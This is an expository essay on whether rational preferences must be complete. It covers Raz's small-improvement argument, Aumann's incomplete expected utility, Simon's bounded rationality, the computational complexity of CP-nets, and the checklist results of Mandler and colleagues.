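# Bounded rationality and the completeness of preferences

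## Complete preferences, gaps, and the argument from limited computation

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent's preferences are complete when, for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Completeness is a standard axiom, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight both argued in 1921 that an agent may leave two options uncompared.

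Some doubts about completeness start from the agent's limits. Every person, firm and computer program is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computation, and there are too many options it might have to compare to go through them pair by pair. Completeness may therefore be required only of an ideal agent without these limits, or it may not be required even of that agent.

### Rankings, ties and gaps

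The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it ranks A at least as high as B. Two more relations come out of this one:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: the agent has A ≽ B but not B ≽ A.
- Indifference, A ∼ B: the agent has both A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Some writers instead start from strict preference and indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a version that does this and defines weak preference as "one or the other". Both approaches give the same results.

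The two axioms that matter here are then short:

- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Suppose someone choosing breakfast ranks oatmeal above cereal, and cereal level with toast. By transitivity she ranks oatmeal above toast, so her preferences over these three dishes are complete. But she has never tasted or thought about kedgeree, and she doesn't rank it above, below or level with oatmeal. This is a preference gap, a pair of options between which the agent has neither a preference nor indifference. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps.

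A gap is easy to confuse with a tie, because in both cases the agent has no preference and may pick at random. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly, since any improvement, however small, breaks an exact tie but may not close a gap. If she is indifferent between cereal and toast, for example, adding a spoonful of good jam to the toast should make her prefer the toast.

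The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B), and neither seems better. Let A+ be the legal career with a slightly higher salary. A+ is better than A, and yet it does not seem better than B. In terms of preferences the reasoning runs like this:

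1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The agent prefers A+ to A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Suppose the agent were indifferent between A and B. Then by step 2 and transitivity it would prefer A+ to B, which contradicts step 3.
5. So it is not indifferent between A and B, and by step 1 it has no preference either. The pair is a gap.

Step 4 uses transitivity, and Thomas Raleigh thinks the argument therefore fails as a case against completeness. As he points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, someone who defends completeness can accept steps 1 to 3, infer from completeness that the agent is indifferent between A and B, and conclude that the agent's preferences violate transitivity. The career case shows only that an agent with such preferences cannot satisfy both axioms. Deciding which axiom to give up requires further reasons.

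Raleigh is right about the logic, and the point limits what the small-improvement test can show. If indifference means ranking two options as exactly equal, so that a small improvement to either one makes it preferred, then the test distinguishes ties from gaps quite well. But it gives no reason to think that gaps are rational. The argument from limited computation does not depend on the test for that, because it derives gaps from limited time and memory rather than from intuitions about careers.

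A more important limit for what follows is that the test detects a gap without showing its cause. Somebody who has never compared oatmeal with kedgeree has probably not compared oatmeal-with-honey with kedgeree either, so she passes the test for a gap just as the would-be clarinettist does. Her gap may close once she tastes the food, while his may be permanent. Donald Regan, whose reply Raleigh reports, holds that a fully rational person in the career case should conclude only that she is uncertain how the two options compare. Other philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang attributes them to a fourth relation, being "on a par". On the definitions used here, an agent that regards two options as on a par in Chang's sense has a preference gap between them.

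### What completeness does in expected utility theory

Completeness owes much of its standing to a theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over gambles have a very simple numerical form if they meet three conditions: they are complete and transitive, they satisfy a continuity condition (if Q ranks between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q), and they satisfy independence (mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not change it). Given all this, there is a utility function u, a rule that gives every outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers P to Q exactly when P has at least as high an expected utility:

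V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, so V(P) is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each euro is worth one unit of utility. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 then has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0, so the agent prefers the first gamble.

The word "exactly" requires preferences to be complete, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. Preferences that match a single list of numbers in both directions therefore cannot have gaps, so an agent with gaps cannot have a utility function in this full sense.

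An agent with gaps in its preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions. The mathematician Robert Aumann began this line of work in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which dropped completeness but kept the other von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) later gave the result its modern form in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. The agent weakly prefers P to Q exactly when every utility function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q. If some functions rank P higher and others rank Q higher, the agent has a preference gap between P and Q.

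Some invented numbers for Raz's two careers show the mechanism:

| Option | Utility function 1 (money counts for more) | Utility function 2 (music counts for more) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Lawyer with a raise | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Clarinettist | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

Both functions rank the lawyer with a raise above the lawyer without one, so that ranking is a preference. They differ on how the clarinettist compares with the lawyer, whether or not the lawyer has the raise, so those two pairs are gaps. This is the small-improvement pattern, and the preferences are transitive.

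The last column shows the kind of single function Aumann could still offer. Whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher average. But a higher average does not always indicate a preference. The clarinettist's average of 7.5 lies between 7 and 8, yet the agent neither prefers the clarinettist to the option at 7 nor prefers the option at 8 to the clarinettist. Many other weightings would work equally well, so this function is not unique in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern's is.

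In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) acknowledged that one of his theorems was false as stated. He showed that it holds for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The version by Dubra and colleagues covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a natural continuity condition guarantees a suitable set of functions when the option space has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

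So we can give up completeness and keep expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the decisiveness that completeness encodes "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". That view is contested, but the theorems remove one reason for resisting it, the fear that preferences would have no orderly structure without completeness.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists three situations in which assuming completeness may be inappropriate: the decision maker has limited powers of discrimination, several decision makers disagree, or an observer has only partial information about the decision maker's preferences. In the third situation, the decision maker's own preferences may be complete. The same set of utility functions can represent either gaps in an agent's preferences or an observer's ignorance of complete preferences. A bounded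 agent that has not finished thinking falls between these two cases, because the observer with partial information is the agent itself.

### Aumann's doubts and Simon's limits

Aumann thought that the completeness axiom, like some other axioms of utility theory, describes real people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a norm. Some choices are highly hypothetical, and a person who will never face them may feel unable to reach an honest decision. Others are too complex for intuition, and a person might prefer not to decide at all. Aumann doubted that rationality requires a decision in either case.

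He also gave an example in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the chances are reversed, she prefers the lottery. She declines to say at what chance of coffee her preference switches. If her preferences were complete and also met the continuity condition, there would be an exact chance at which she was indifferent, but it is hard to see what she would gain by finding it.

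Aumann was concerned with particular comparisons that are idle or hard, so neither reason is quite a claim about computing power. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who also helped found artificial intelligence, is the main source for the claim that an agent's limits belong in the theory of rational choice itself. He first worked out the idea in a 1953 study for the RAND Corporation, published it in 1955, and first used the term "bounded rationality" in a 1957 book, as McSweeney (2010) recounts in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

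Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what the classical theory requires of a choosing organism. One requirement is a complete ordering, which means the organism must always be able to specify, consistently, that one outcome is better than, worse than or as good as any other. Simon saw no evidence that people can do the computations the theory requires in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they instead set a level that counts as good enough and take the first option that reaches it. Somebody selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and waits for an offer that high. Somebody comparing jobs sets separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and doesn't need to decide how much of one would make up for less of another. In chess, this approach can greatly reduce the number of variations to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a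 middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed fewer than 100 when he searched for a good move instead of the best one.

The job example combines two separate problems. A person may fail to rank two jobs because working out the consequences takes too long, or because she has no weights for trading salary against climate. More computation helps with the first problem but may not help with the second. Simon mentions both problems and applies the same rule to them. This is reasonable for modeling how people choose, but less helpful for finding out what rationality requires.

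He distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how it would behave with greater powers, as judged by a fuller model of rationality. He did not claim that the fuller model was wrong.

### The argument in premises

Put Simon's limits together with Aumann's doubts about the norm, and the result is an argument against completeness as a requirement on real agents:

1. A bounded agent cannot compare all the pairs in a large option space.
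2. A pair that the agent has not compared is a preference gap.
3. Rationality does not require what an agent cannot do, or what costs more than it is worth.
4. So rationality does not require completeness of bounded agents.

The argument is valid. A single gap makes preferences incomplete, so (1) and (2) imply that no bounded agent with many options can have complete preferences. It then follows from (3) that such an agent is not required to have them. However, all three premises can be questioned.

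Premise (1) is clearly true if an agent has to compare options one pair at a time. But a utility function assigns each option a number and ranks any two options by their numbers. An agent with a short rule for computing those numbers might have complete preferences without ever going through the pairs, so whether (1) is true depends on how much computation a full ranking requires.

Whether premise (2) is true depends on what a preference is. Raleigh notes that the word sometimes means actual choice, sometimes hypothetical choice, and sometimes a mental state that explains choice. The breakfaster has no present attitude to kedgeree, but if her preference is what she would choose after tasting and reflecting, she may already have one without knowing it. We can call a pair of options an unresolved comparison if an agent has not ranked them but would after thinking for longer, and a lasting gap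 if the agent would not rank them however long it thought. Limited computation explains unresolved comparisons but not lasting gaps, which an ideal agent could also have. If unresolved comparisons are not real gaps, (2) is false and the argument fails.

Premise (3) makes two claims. The claim about inability raises an old dispute over whether a standard still applies if nobody can meet it. The claim about cost raises the question of when further thought is worthwhile. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

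Hansson (1996), in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, gives some support to the claim about the effort of comparison. He derives the axioms from the principles that preferences exist to guide choice and that agents should avoid excessive effort in comparing options. For a single decision, much weaker conditions than completeness and transitivity are enough. An agent that has found an option at least as good as every other on the menu doesn't need to rank the others against each other. Hansson recovers completeness only by also requiring that the same preferences still guide choice after any options are removed from the menu. Any two options could be the ones left, so the agent must be able to compare every pair. The value of completeness to an agent therefore depends on how many different menus it expects to face.

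Even if all three premises hold, (4) leaves room for a weaker requirement, for instance that an agent's preferences be coherently extendable, meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking any other rule of rationality. It also leaves open what an agent with gaps could lose over a long run of choices. The conclusion matters for AI systems because some proposals for keeping them under human control rely on gaps in their preferences. Researchers can measure how complete the preferences of current language models are. It is harder to establish whether a gap would survive more computation, and a design that relies on an unresolved comparison could fail once the system has more computation available.

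## How many comparisons a full ranking takes, and how a short rule avoids them

We can start testing premise (1), that a bounded agent cannot compare all the pairs in a large option space, by counting the comparisons a full ranking takes.

### Counting comparisons

Suppose first that the agent compares every pair of options separately. Each of the n options can be paired with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For a million options, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which would take almost 16,000 years at one per second.

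Transitivity makes most of these comparisons unnecessary. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C doesn't have to compare A and C. Without ties, n options have n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons have at most 2ᵏ patterns of results, and they can always identify the right order only if 2ᵏ is at least n!. In the worst case, the agent therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million options, this is about 1.85 × 10⁷ comparisons, or seven months at one per second. Good sorting methods get close to this limit. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones, never needs more than 1.9 × 10⁷ comparisons for a million options.

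An agent that only wants the best option can keep a current favourite and compare it with each of the others in turn. This takes n − 1 comparisons for n options, so a million options take 999,999 comparisons, or less than twelve days at one per second. No method can guarantee finding the best option with fewer, because every other option has to lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser. Finding the best option is enough for a single decision, which fits Hansson's argument that completeness matters only to an agent that expects to face many different menus.

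Sorting saves comparisons by inferring some results from others, but it works only if every comparison the agent makes has a result. Gaps don't allow the same inference, because two gaps do not imply a third. Somebody may be unable to rank oatmeal against kedgeree, or kedgeree against toast, and still prefer oatmeal to toast. An agent that can't rank any two of its million options would have to check all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs to establish this, since any pair it skipped might be the exception. An agent with a complete ranking of a million options could discover it with about 1/27,000 as many comparisons. So if the agent has to work pair by pair, finding all its gaps can take much more effort than finding a complete ranking.

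When options are combinations of features, there can be far more than a million of them. If someone ordering a custom-built house has to answer 50 yes/no questions, such as whether to have a cellar or a second bathroom, they are choosing among 2⁵⁰ houses, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

| Task | Comparisons for n options | A million options | 2⁵⁰ options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
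| Sort all the options | about log₂(n!) | 1.85 × 10⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Find the best option | n − 1 | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A computer that made a billion comparisons per second would find the best house in 13 days and sort all the houses in under two years, but it would need about 20 trillion years to compare every pair. Each additional feature doubles the number of houses, so with 100 features, even finding the best one would take about 40 trillion years. Premise (1) is therefore true of any agent that makes one comparison at a time, however fast, as long as the options have enough features.

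### When a single comparison is hard

So far each comparison has counted as one step. This is reasonable for tasting two dishes. But an agent that can't list its preferences pair by pair has to store them in a shorter form and work out individual comparisons from that, which can take a very long time.

A well-studied short form is the CP-net, or conditional preference network, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, developed so that computers could handle people's stated preferences. A CP-net consists of statements about one feature at a time. Each statement may depend on a few other features and holds only with everything else equal. In their smallest example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine to red with fish soup, and red to white with vegetable soup. These three statements are enough to rank all four possible dinners:

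1. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, by the statement about wine with fish soup.
2. Fish soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with red, by the statement about soup, since the wine is the same.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with white, by the statement about wine with vegetable soup.

Transitivity supplies the other three pairs, so the diner's preferences over these dinners are complete, but statements of this form don't guarantee completeness. Boutilier and colleagues then add a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and because she doesn't want two fish courses, she prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish. Her preferred wine still depends on the soup. These five statements rank 27 of the 28 pairs among the eight possible dinners. The remaining pair is meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable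 soup and red wine. The first dinner has the better main course, but its soup is wrong for the main course and its wine is wrong for the soup, while both are right in the second. The statements don't determine whether the better main course outweighs those two faults.

Boutilier and colleagues take the statements to contain too little information to rank such a pair. The diner may have a real gap in her preferences, or she may have a preference that nobody asked her about. The same structure can represent either case, as with Nau's sets of utility functions.

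To show that one dinner is better than another, an agent has to find a chain of single changes from the worse to the better, where each change is an improvement according to some statement. If the dependences never run in a circle, the CP-net implies a preference exactly when such a chain exists. In the soup example, one chain goes from vegetable soup with white wine to fish soup with white wine in a single step. A longer one changes the wine to red, then the soup to fish, and then the wine back to white. In larger networks, even the shortest chain may be long, and features may have to switch back and forth many times.

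The difficulty of the search depends on the pattern of dependences. For yes/no features, Boutilier and colleagues proved that when the dependences form a tree, in which each feature depends on at most one other, the time needed grows only with the square of the number of features. Once features can depend on several others, the problem can become NP-complete. A fast method for an NP-complete problem would also solve a great many other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. ("Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

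Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, settled the general case, in which dependences may run in a circle. In their example, a diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish. Each choice depends on the other, yet the preferences are consistent. The paper proves that deciding whether one option beats another in these general networks is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

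The proof uses a link with planning. In STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems in artificial intelligence, a state of the world is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action has preconditions and effects. Deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Boutilier and colleagues had pointed out that a chain of improvements is a kind of plan, in which each preference statement acts as an action that changes one feature. Goldsmith and colleagues showed the reverse, that any STRIPS problem can be turned into a question about which of two options a CP-net ranks higher. An agent that could always make this comparison quickly could therefore solve any STRIPS problem quickly.

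Their construction includes a counter made of yes/no features that has to run through all its values one by one. A counter with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ values, so a chain of improvements between two options can have more than 10¹⁵ steps. They also proved that deciding whether neither of two options beats the other is PSPACE-complete. An agent that stores its preferences in a large CP-net may therefore be unable to find out whether a particular pair is a gap in its preferences.

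These results describe the worst case, which people may rarely encounter. Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to invent sensible networks with circles, because a circle implies that the features in it are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that networks without circles cannot express some very simple preferences, such as those of the diner who matches wine to food. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, because the comparisons can be NP-complete even without circles.

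Someone might still suspect that the trouble lies in the format, and that an agent with an ordinary utility function would escape it. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives a reason to doubt this. Consider a regulator who has to approve or reject a drug, with the following made-up utilities:

| Action | Drug is safe | Drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
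| Reject | 4 | 4 |

Approval has the higher expected utility when the probability that the drug is safe is more than one third. Her preferences over outcomes are simple, since there are only two options and her utility function has four entries. But she still has to work out the probability from a test result, and that calculation can be too hard for her even though she knows exactly how the testing process works.

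Liu's proof starts from a problem about logical circuits: given a circuit with many yes/no inputs, does it output 1 for more than half of the possible inputs? With 50 inputs, a direct count has to cover 2⁵⁰ cases. Liu then designs a testing process around the circuit so that, after a certain result, the probability that the drug is safe is

(1 − z) · p⁻ + z · p⁺

where z is the share of inputs for which the circuit outputs 1. Let p⁻ be slightly less than one third and p⁺ greater than one third by the same amount. The probability is then above one third exactly when z is above one half. If the regulator could always pick the better action, she could also solve the circuit problem, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that. Liu proves the same for every fixed decision problem of this kind, unless one action is best whatever the facts are.

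When z is close to one half, the regulator loses very little by choosing wrongly, so she might settle for coming close to the best choice. If she always rejects, she gets at least 40% of the expected utility of the better action, because in the worst case the drug is safe and she gets 4 instead of 10. According to Liu's second theorem, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee her even slightly more than 40% after every possible test result, unless P = NP (meaning that NP-complete problems have fast solutions). She can do much better if the test has a manageable number of possible results and she accepts a small risk of failure. She can then simulate the testing process many times and go by the frequencies, which brings her average performance close to the best possible. So the proven difficulty lies in comparing two options correctly every time, and a rough comparison that is usually right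 may be feasible.

### Ranking by rule

A defender of completeness can accept all of these numbers and still reject premise (1), because an agent with a rule does not need to go through the pairs one by one. Suppose the house buyer gives each of the 50 features a number of points and compares any two houses by adding up the points for each. Those 50 numbers are enough to rank all 6 × 10²⁹ pairs. She will never make most of these comparisons, but for any pair, her rule determines whether she prefers one house or is indifferent.

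The rule doesn't have to involve numbers. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, study agents that choose by checklist, which means going through desirable properties in a fixed order. At each step the agent drops the options that lack the property. If none of the remaining options has it, the agent keeps them all and moves on. Suppose someone looking for a flat first checks whether it is near work, then whether it has a garden, and then whether it is quiet, and suppose three flats are available:

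| Flat | Near work | Garden | Quiet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Q | no | yes | no | 2 |
| R | no | no | yes | 1 |

None of the flats is near work, so she keeps all three. She then drops R because it has no garden, and Q because it isn't quiet, and takes P. She doesn't use the score column, which gives 4 points for being near work, 2 for a garden and 1 for quiet. But whichever flats are on offer, she ends up with one that has the highest score.

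Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who chooses by checklist, however long the list, chooses as if maximizing a complete and transitive preference. Such procedures are therefore much closer to maximizing utility than psychologists have often suggested. Psychologists have often presented them as an alternative for people with little time or computing power. The checklist gives every option a string of yeses and noes, so any two options can be compared. If their strings are identical, the agent treats them as tied. Otherwise, the option with the "yes" at the first place where the strings differ ranks higher.

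Checklists can also be very short. An agent that sorts its options into levels, with ties inside each level, can use far fewer properties than levels. The first property can separate the upper half of the levels from the lower half, the second can split each half in two, and so on, so k properties can distinguish 2ᵏ levels. In the flat example, three properties distinguish eight levels. A list of 20 is enough for a million levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If the house buyer puts her 50 features in order of importance, she has a strict ranking of all 2⁵⁰ houses and can compare any two in at most 50 steps.

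The method can work even with infinitely many levels. Someone who always wants the largest number can use properties of the form "is at least z", one for each fraction z. The list is infinite, but if the menu is finite, only the largest number will be left after finitely many steps. Mandler and colleagues extend this result to every agent that maximizes a utility function on finite menus. On some infinite menus, such as all the numbers from 0 to a given number no larger than 1, the agent may keep getting closer to the best option without ever finishing.

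A later result suggests that complete preferences also allow faster choices. *Rational agents are the quickest* (Mandler, 2015) considers agents that go through a sequence of criteria and choose by the first one that ranks the pair. Each criterion can make only a limited number of distinctions. Whatever this limit is, an agent can make choices that maximize complete and transitive preferences with the smallest possible number of criteria. But for any "irrational" preference, there is some limit at which the shortest sequence is not enough. An earlier version, *Rationality and the speed of decision-making* (Mandler, 2009), also finds that agents with nonrational preferences sometimes need more criteria.

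The safest reading is that the result establishes a speed advantage over preferences that violate transitivity but leaves the comparison with incomplete preferences open. The abstracts of the two papers don't mention incomplete preferences, and the set-up fits violations of transitivity better. Someone whose choices run in a circle still chooses from every pair, whereas an agent with a gap has a pair that none of its criteria ranks, and it is unclear what the procedure would then have it choose. Mandler also doesn't regard gaps as irrational in general, and in *Economics without Preferences* denies that people are irrational when they are of several minds about a trade-off and reach no preference judgment. If "irrational" here does cover every preference that isn't both complete and transitive, then limited computation would be a reason to avoid gaps and a serious problem for the argument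 against completeness.

Whether an agent with gaps in its ranking is quicker than one with a full ranking depends on what counts as one criterion. In the example of the lawyer, the lawyer with a raise, and the clarinettist, an agent that ranks only the two legal careers can't do so with yes/no properties, because a checklist never leaves gaps. It can do so with a single criterion of another kind, "compare two legal careers by salary". A strict ranking of all three careers by yes/no properties takes two criteria. The agent with gaps uses fewer criteria here, but a criterion that applies only to some pairs may be more complicated to store and use.

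### Cheap rankings and accurate ones

The checklist results refute premise (1) as it stands, because an agent with very little memory can have a ranking that covers every pair in an enormous option space. But they show only that such a ranking exists, and completeness on its own is a very weak requirement. The simplest complete ranking assigns 0 to every option. It is transitive, takes almost no memory to store and needs no computation to apply, but an agent that adopted it would be indifferent between any two options, including a month's holiday and a broken leg.

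Less extreme rules can go wrong in the same way. The woman looking for a flat has no property about rent on her checklist, so it ranks flat P level with the same flat at €50 less a month. If she would rather pay less, the list's ranking is complete but doesn't match her preferences. Her list also puts a noisy flat near work with no garden (4 points) above a quiet flat with a garden farther away (3 points), though she may well feel that a garden and quiet together make up for a longer journey. Mandler and colleagues point out that checklists can express such trade-offs, but the agent then needs more complicated properties, such as "is near work, or else has a garden and is quiet". She must already have decided the trade-off to write that property down.

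The same circularity affects the figure of 20 properties for a million levels. For an arbitrary ranking, the first property on the short list is "belongs to the upper half of my ranking", and an agent can check this only if it already knows where the option stands. The count of 20 therefore leaves out the work of checking each property. Mandler and colleagues give the example of doctors deciding whether to prescribe a certain antibiotic to a child with pneumonia. Using a simple checklist, they withhold it if the fever has lasted less than two days or the child is under three, and otherwise prescribe it. A checklist with just one property gives the same decisions, but that property amounts to "is the treatment that the longer list recommends for this child". As Mandler and colleagues remark, the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use.

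Short rules can express only a minute fraction of the possible rankings. Writing down an arbitrary strict ranking of n options takes log₂(n!) bits, the same as the number of comparisons for sorting them. That is about 2.3 megabytes for a million options and nearly seven million gigabytes for the 2⁵⁰ houses. A rule that lists the 50 features in order of importance and notes whether the buyer wants each one or wants to avoid it takes about 264 bits.

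The defender can answer that everyone's preferences over houses have a pattern, which is why adding up points works as well as it does. This is a good answer for many everyday choices, but the agent still has to find the pattern, and the dinner example shows how easily a convenient rule can go beyond it. Boutilier and colleagues prove that for any CP-net without circles, an agent can quickly arrange a list of options in a complete order that agrees with all the statements. One way is to rank first by the feature on which the others depend, which for the three-course dinner puts every dinner with meat above every dinner with fish. This order agrees with all 27 of the implied preferences, but it also puts the meat dinner with the wrong soup and wine above the well-matched fish dinner, and nothing the diner said supports that ranking. Checking whether the statements imply a given preference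 can be NP-complete, so it can be easier to produce a complete order than to find out which preferences the statements leave open.

How much an agent can lose by a cheap complete ranking is the subject of Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. Camara considers agents that choose many things at once under risk, such as an investor with dozens of assets or a shopper with hundreds of products, and asks which of them can maximize expected utility in a reasonable time. For agents who treat the different choices symmetrically, the answer is only those whose utility is a sum of separate parts:

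u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Someone with this kind of utility function can decide about each asset without considering the others. An investor who cares about her total income fits the formula only if she is risk-neutral. If she is risk-averse, her best choice of one asset depends on the rest of her portfolio, and no fast method can always find the best combination, assuming again that P and NP differ. For agents without the symmetry, such as the shopper, Camara proves a similar result under a stronger assumption. Such agents can handle a limited amount of dependence between choices.

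The investor could still treat each asset separately. She would choose quickly, and her choices would fit a complete and transitive preference that satisfies all the axioms of expected utility, but that preference would not be her own. Camara proves that, for many goals, no fast method whose choices satisfy these axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best attainable result, however small. Other fast methods guarantee a decent fraction, such as a half or two thirds, but their choices violate the axioms. An agent with such a goal can have at most two of three things: choices that fit the axioms, a reasonable running time, and a guarantee of doing fairly well by its own goal.

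This comes close to supporting the argument against completeness. However, the good approximate methods in Camara's paper break the continuity axiom or choose partly at random, and neither is the same as having a gap in one's preferences. The paper therefore gives a reason not to insist on all the expected utility axioms together, but completeness may not be the one to drop. Also, as Liu observes, the difficulty in Camara's setting comes from the huge number of combinations on offer, so the result is more about choosing from large menus than about comparing two given options.

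An agent can't easily tell from its past choices whether its easily computed ranking is the right one. Camara contrasts the hardness result with one by Echenique and colleagues (2011), who showed that if some preference fits a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then one that is easy to compute fits it too. A simple rule may thus match everything the agent has chosen so far and still misrank the next pair. Similarly, chess programs can score any position immediately, but they still search ahead because that score is often wrong.

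A complete ranking can therefore take little computation, but a ranking that is also accurate, meaning right about every pair by the agent's own goals, can take more than any real agent could do. Premise (1) is false if "compare" means only that the agent has some rule that ranks the pair. If the ranking must also be accurate, the premise is true of many large option spaces, but limited computation then no longer forces the agent to have gaps in its preferences. When an accurate comparison takes too much computation, the agent can leave the pair unranked or rank it by a rule that may be wrong.

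## Comparisons not yet worked out and comparisons with no answer

An agent that can't afford an accurate comparison may leave a pair of options unranked, and by premise (2) it then has a preference gap. Whether this is right depends on what "preference" means, and three senses of the word matter here:

- A formed judgment: the agent has considered the two options and concluded that one is better or that they are equally good.
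- A disposition to choose: the agent would take one option over the other if it had to choose now.
- A reflective verdict: the agent would rank the options if it could think about them without limit.

Suppose two publishers have each sent a translator an eighty-page contract, and she has read neither. She hasn't judged which is better, so in that sense her preferences have a gap. But if she had to sign one within a minute, she would pick the one from the publisher whose name she knows, so she does have a disposition. If she read both and worked out what every clause meant for her, she might conclude that the other contract is clearly better, in which case she also has a reflective verdict, and it contradicts her disposition.

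She might instead find that one contract pays more while the other gives her more say over her work, and be unable to work out how much that say is worth, however long she thinks. Her preferences would then have a lasting gap, not just a comparison she hadn't yet worked out. She cannot know which it is before she reads the contracts.

An agent that has to choose will always do something, but this doesn't prove that it had a disposition to choose that way. If the translator would toss a coin, she has no settled tendency towards either contract. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) draws a related distinction for gambles. It treats indifference as a strong disposition, roughly a willingness to swap either gamble for the other, and incomparability as merely the lack of any expressed disposition to choose between them.

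If preferences are formed judgments, premise (2) is true almost by definition. But the argument then concludes only that rationality doesn't require a bounded agent to have thought about every pair in advance, and few defenders of completeness would insist that it does. If preferences are dispositions, the premise is false of any agent that reliably follows a rule, such as a checklist. If they are reflective verdicts, it is false of every unresolved comparison. To get a more interesting conclusion from limited computation, a critic of completeness has to show that there is often no fact about what the agent would choose or conclude.

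### Preferences that nobody has computed

In an exchange on an online forum, one participant called completeness crazy because all real agents are bounded and use resources to process every bit of information, and so don't have complete preferences. The participant said an agent with complete preferences would be a frightening god, much bigger than the universe it lives in. Another participant replied that some pairs do take a lot of resources to compare, but that the preference relation still covers them, even if working it out is impractical.

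The first participant is right only if having a preference requires having computed it. The remark about the universe also assumes that the agent stores a separate preference for each pair of options, but an agent with a short rule for comparing options doesn't have to.

The reply is right only if something about the agent already settles the comparison, as the definition of π settles digits that nobody has computed. A program with a fixed utility function and fixed beliefs meets this condition because its code and data determine how it would rank any two options, whether or not anyone runs it. It is much less clear what in a person would determine such a ranking.

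The same reply also described the agent as starting with a partial ordering and having to calculate one of its transitive closures, which is hard and has no unique result. This isn't quite right, because the transitive closure of an ordering is the smallest transitive relation that contains it, so there is only one. For the woman choosing breakfast, the closure adds that oatmeal is better than toast, whether or not she has noticed, but it adds nothing about kedgeree. The complete ranking isn't unique, since some complete rankings that agree with her judgments put kedgeree at the top and others put it at the bottom. Unless something else about her singles out one of these rankings, comparisons with kedgeree have no answer for her to compute, and the reply fails for them.

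In another discussion of the same axioms, a participant used bounded rationality as an example against completeness. Suppose somebody asks whether he prefers A to B, and he has never considered one of them. When the choice comes up, he will see at once that evaluating it fully would take more effort than he is willing to spend. So he will form a preference from whatever rules of thumb come to mind, what he already knows, and perhaps a little research. That preference will depend on accidents, including what has happened in his life by then. He concluded that no realistic observer could model him as having complete preferences, though an all-knowing one might.

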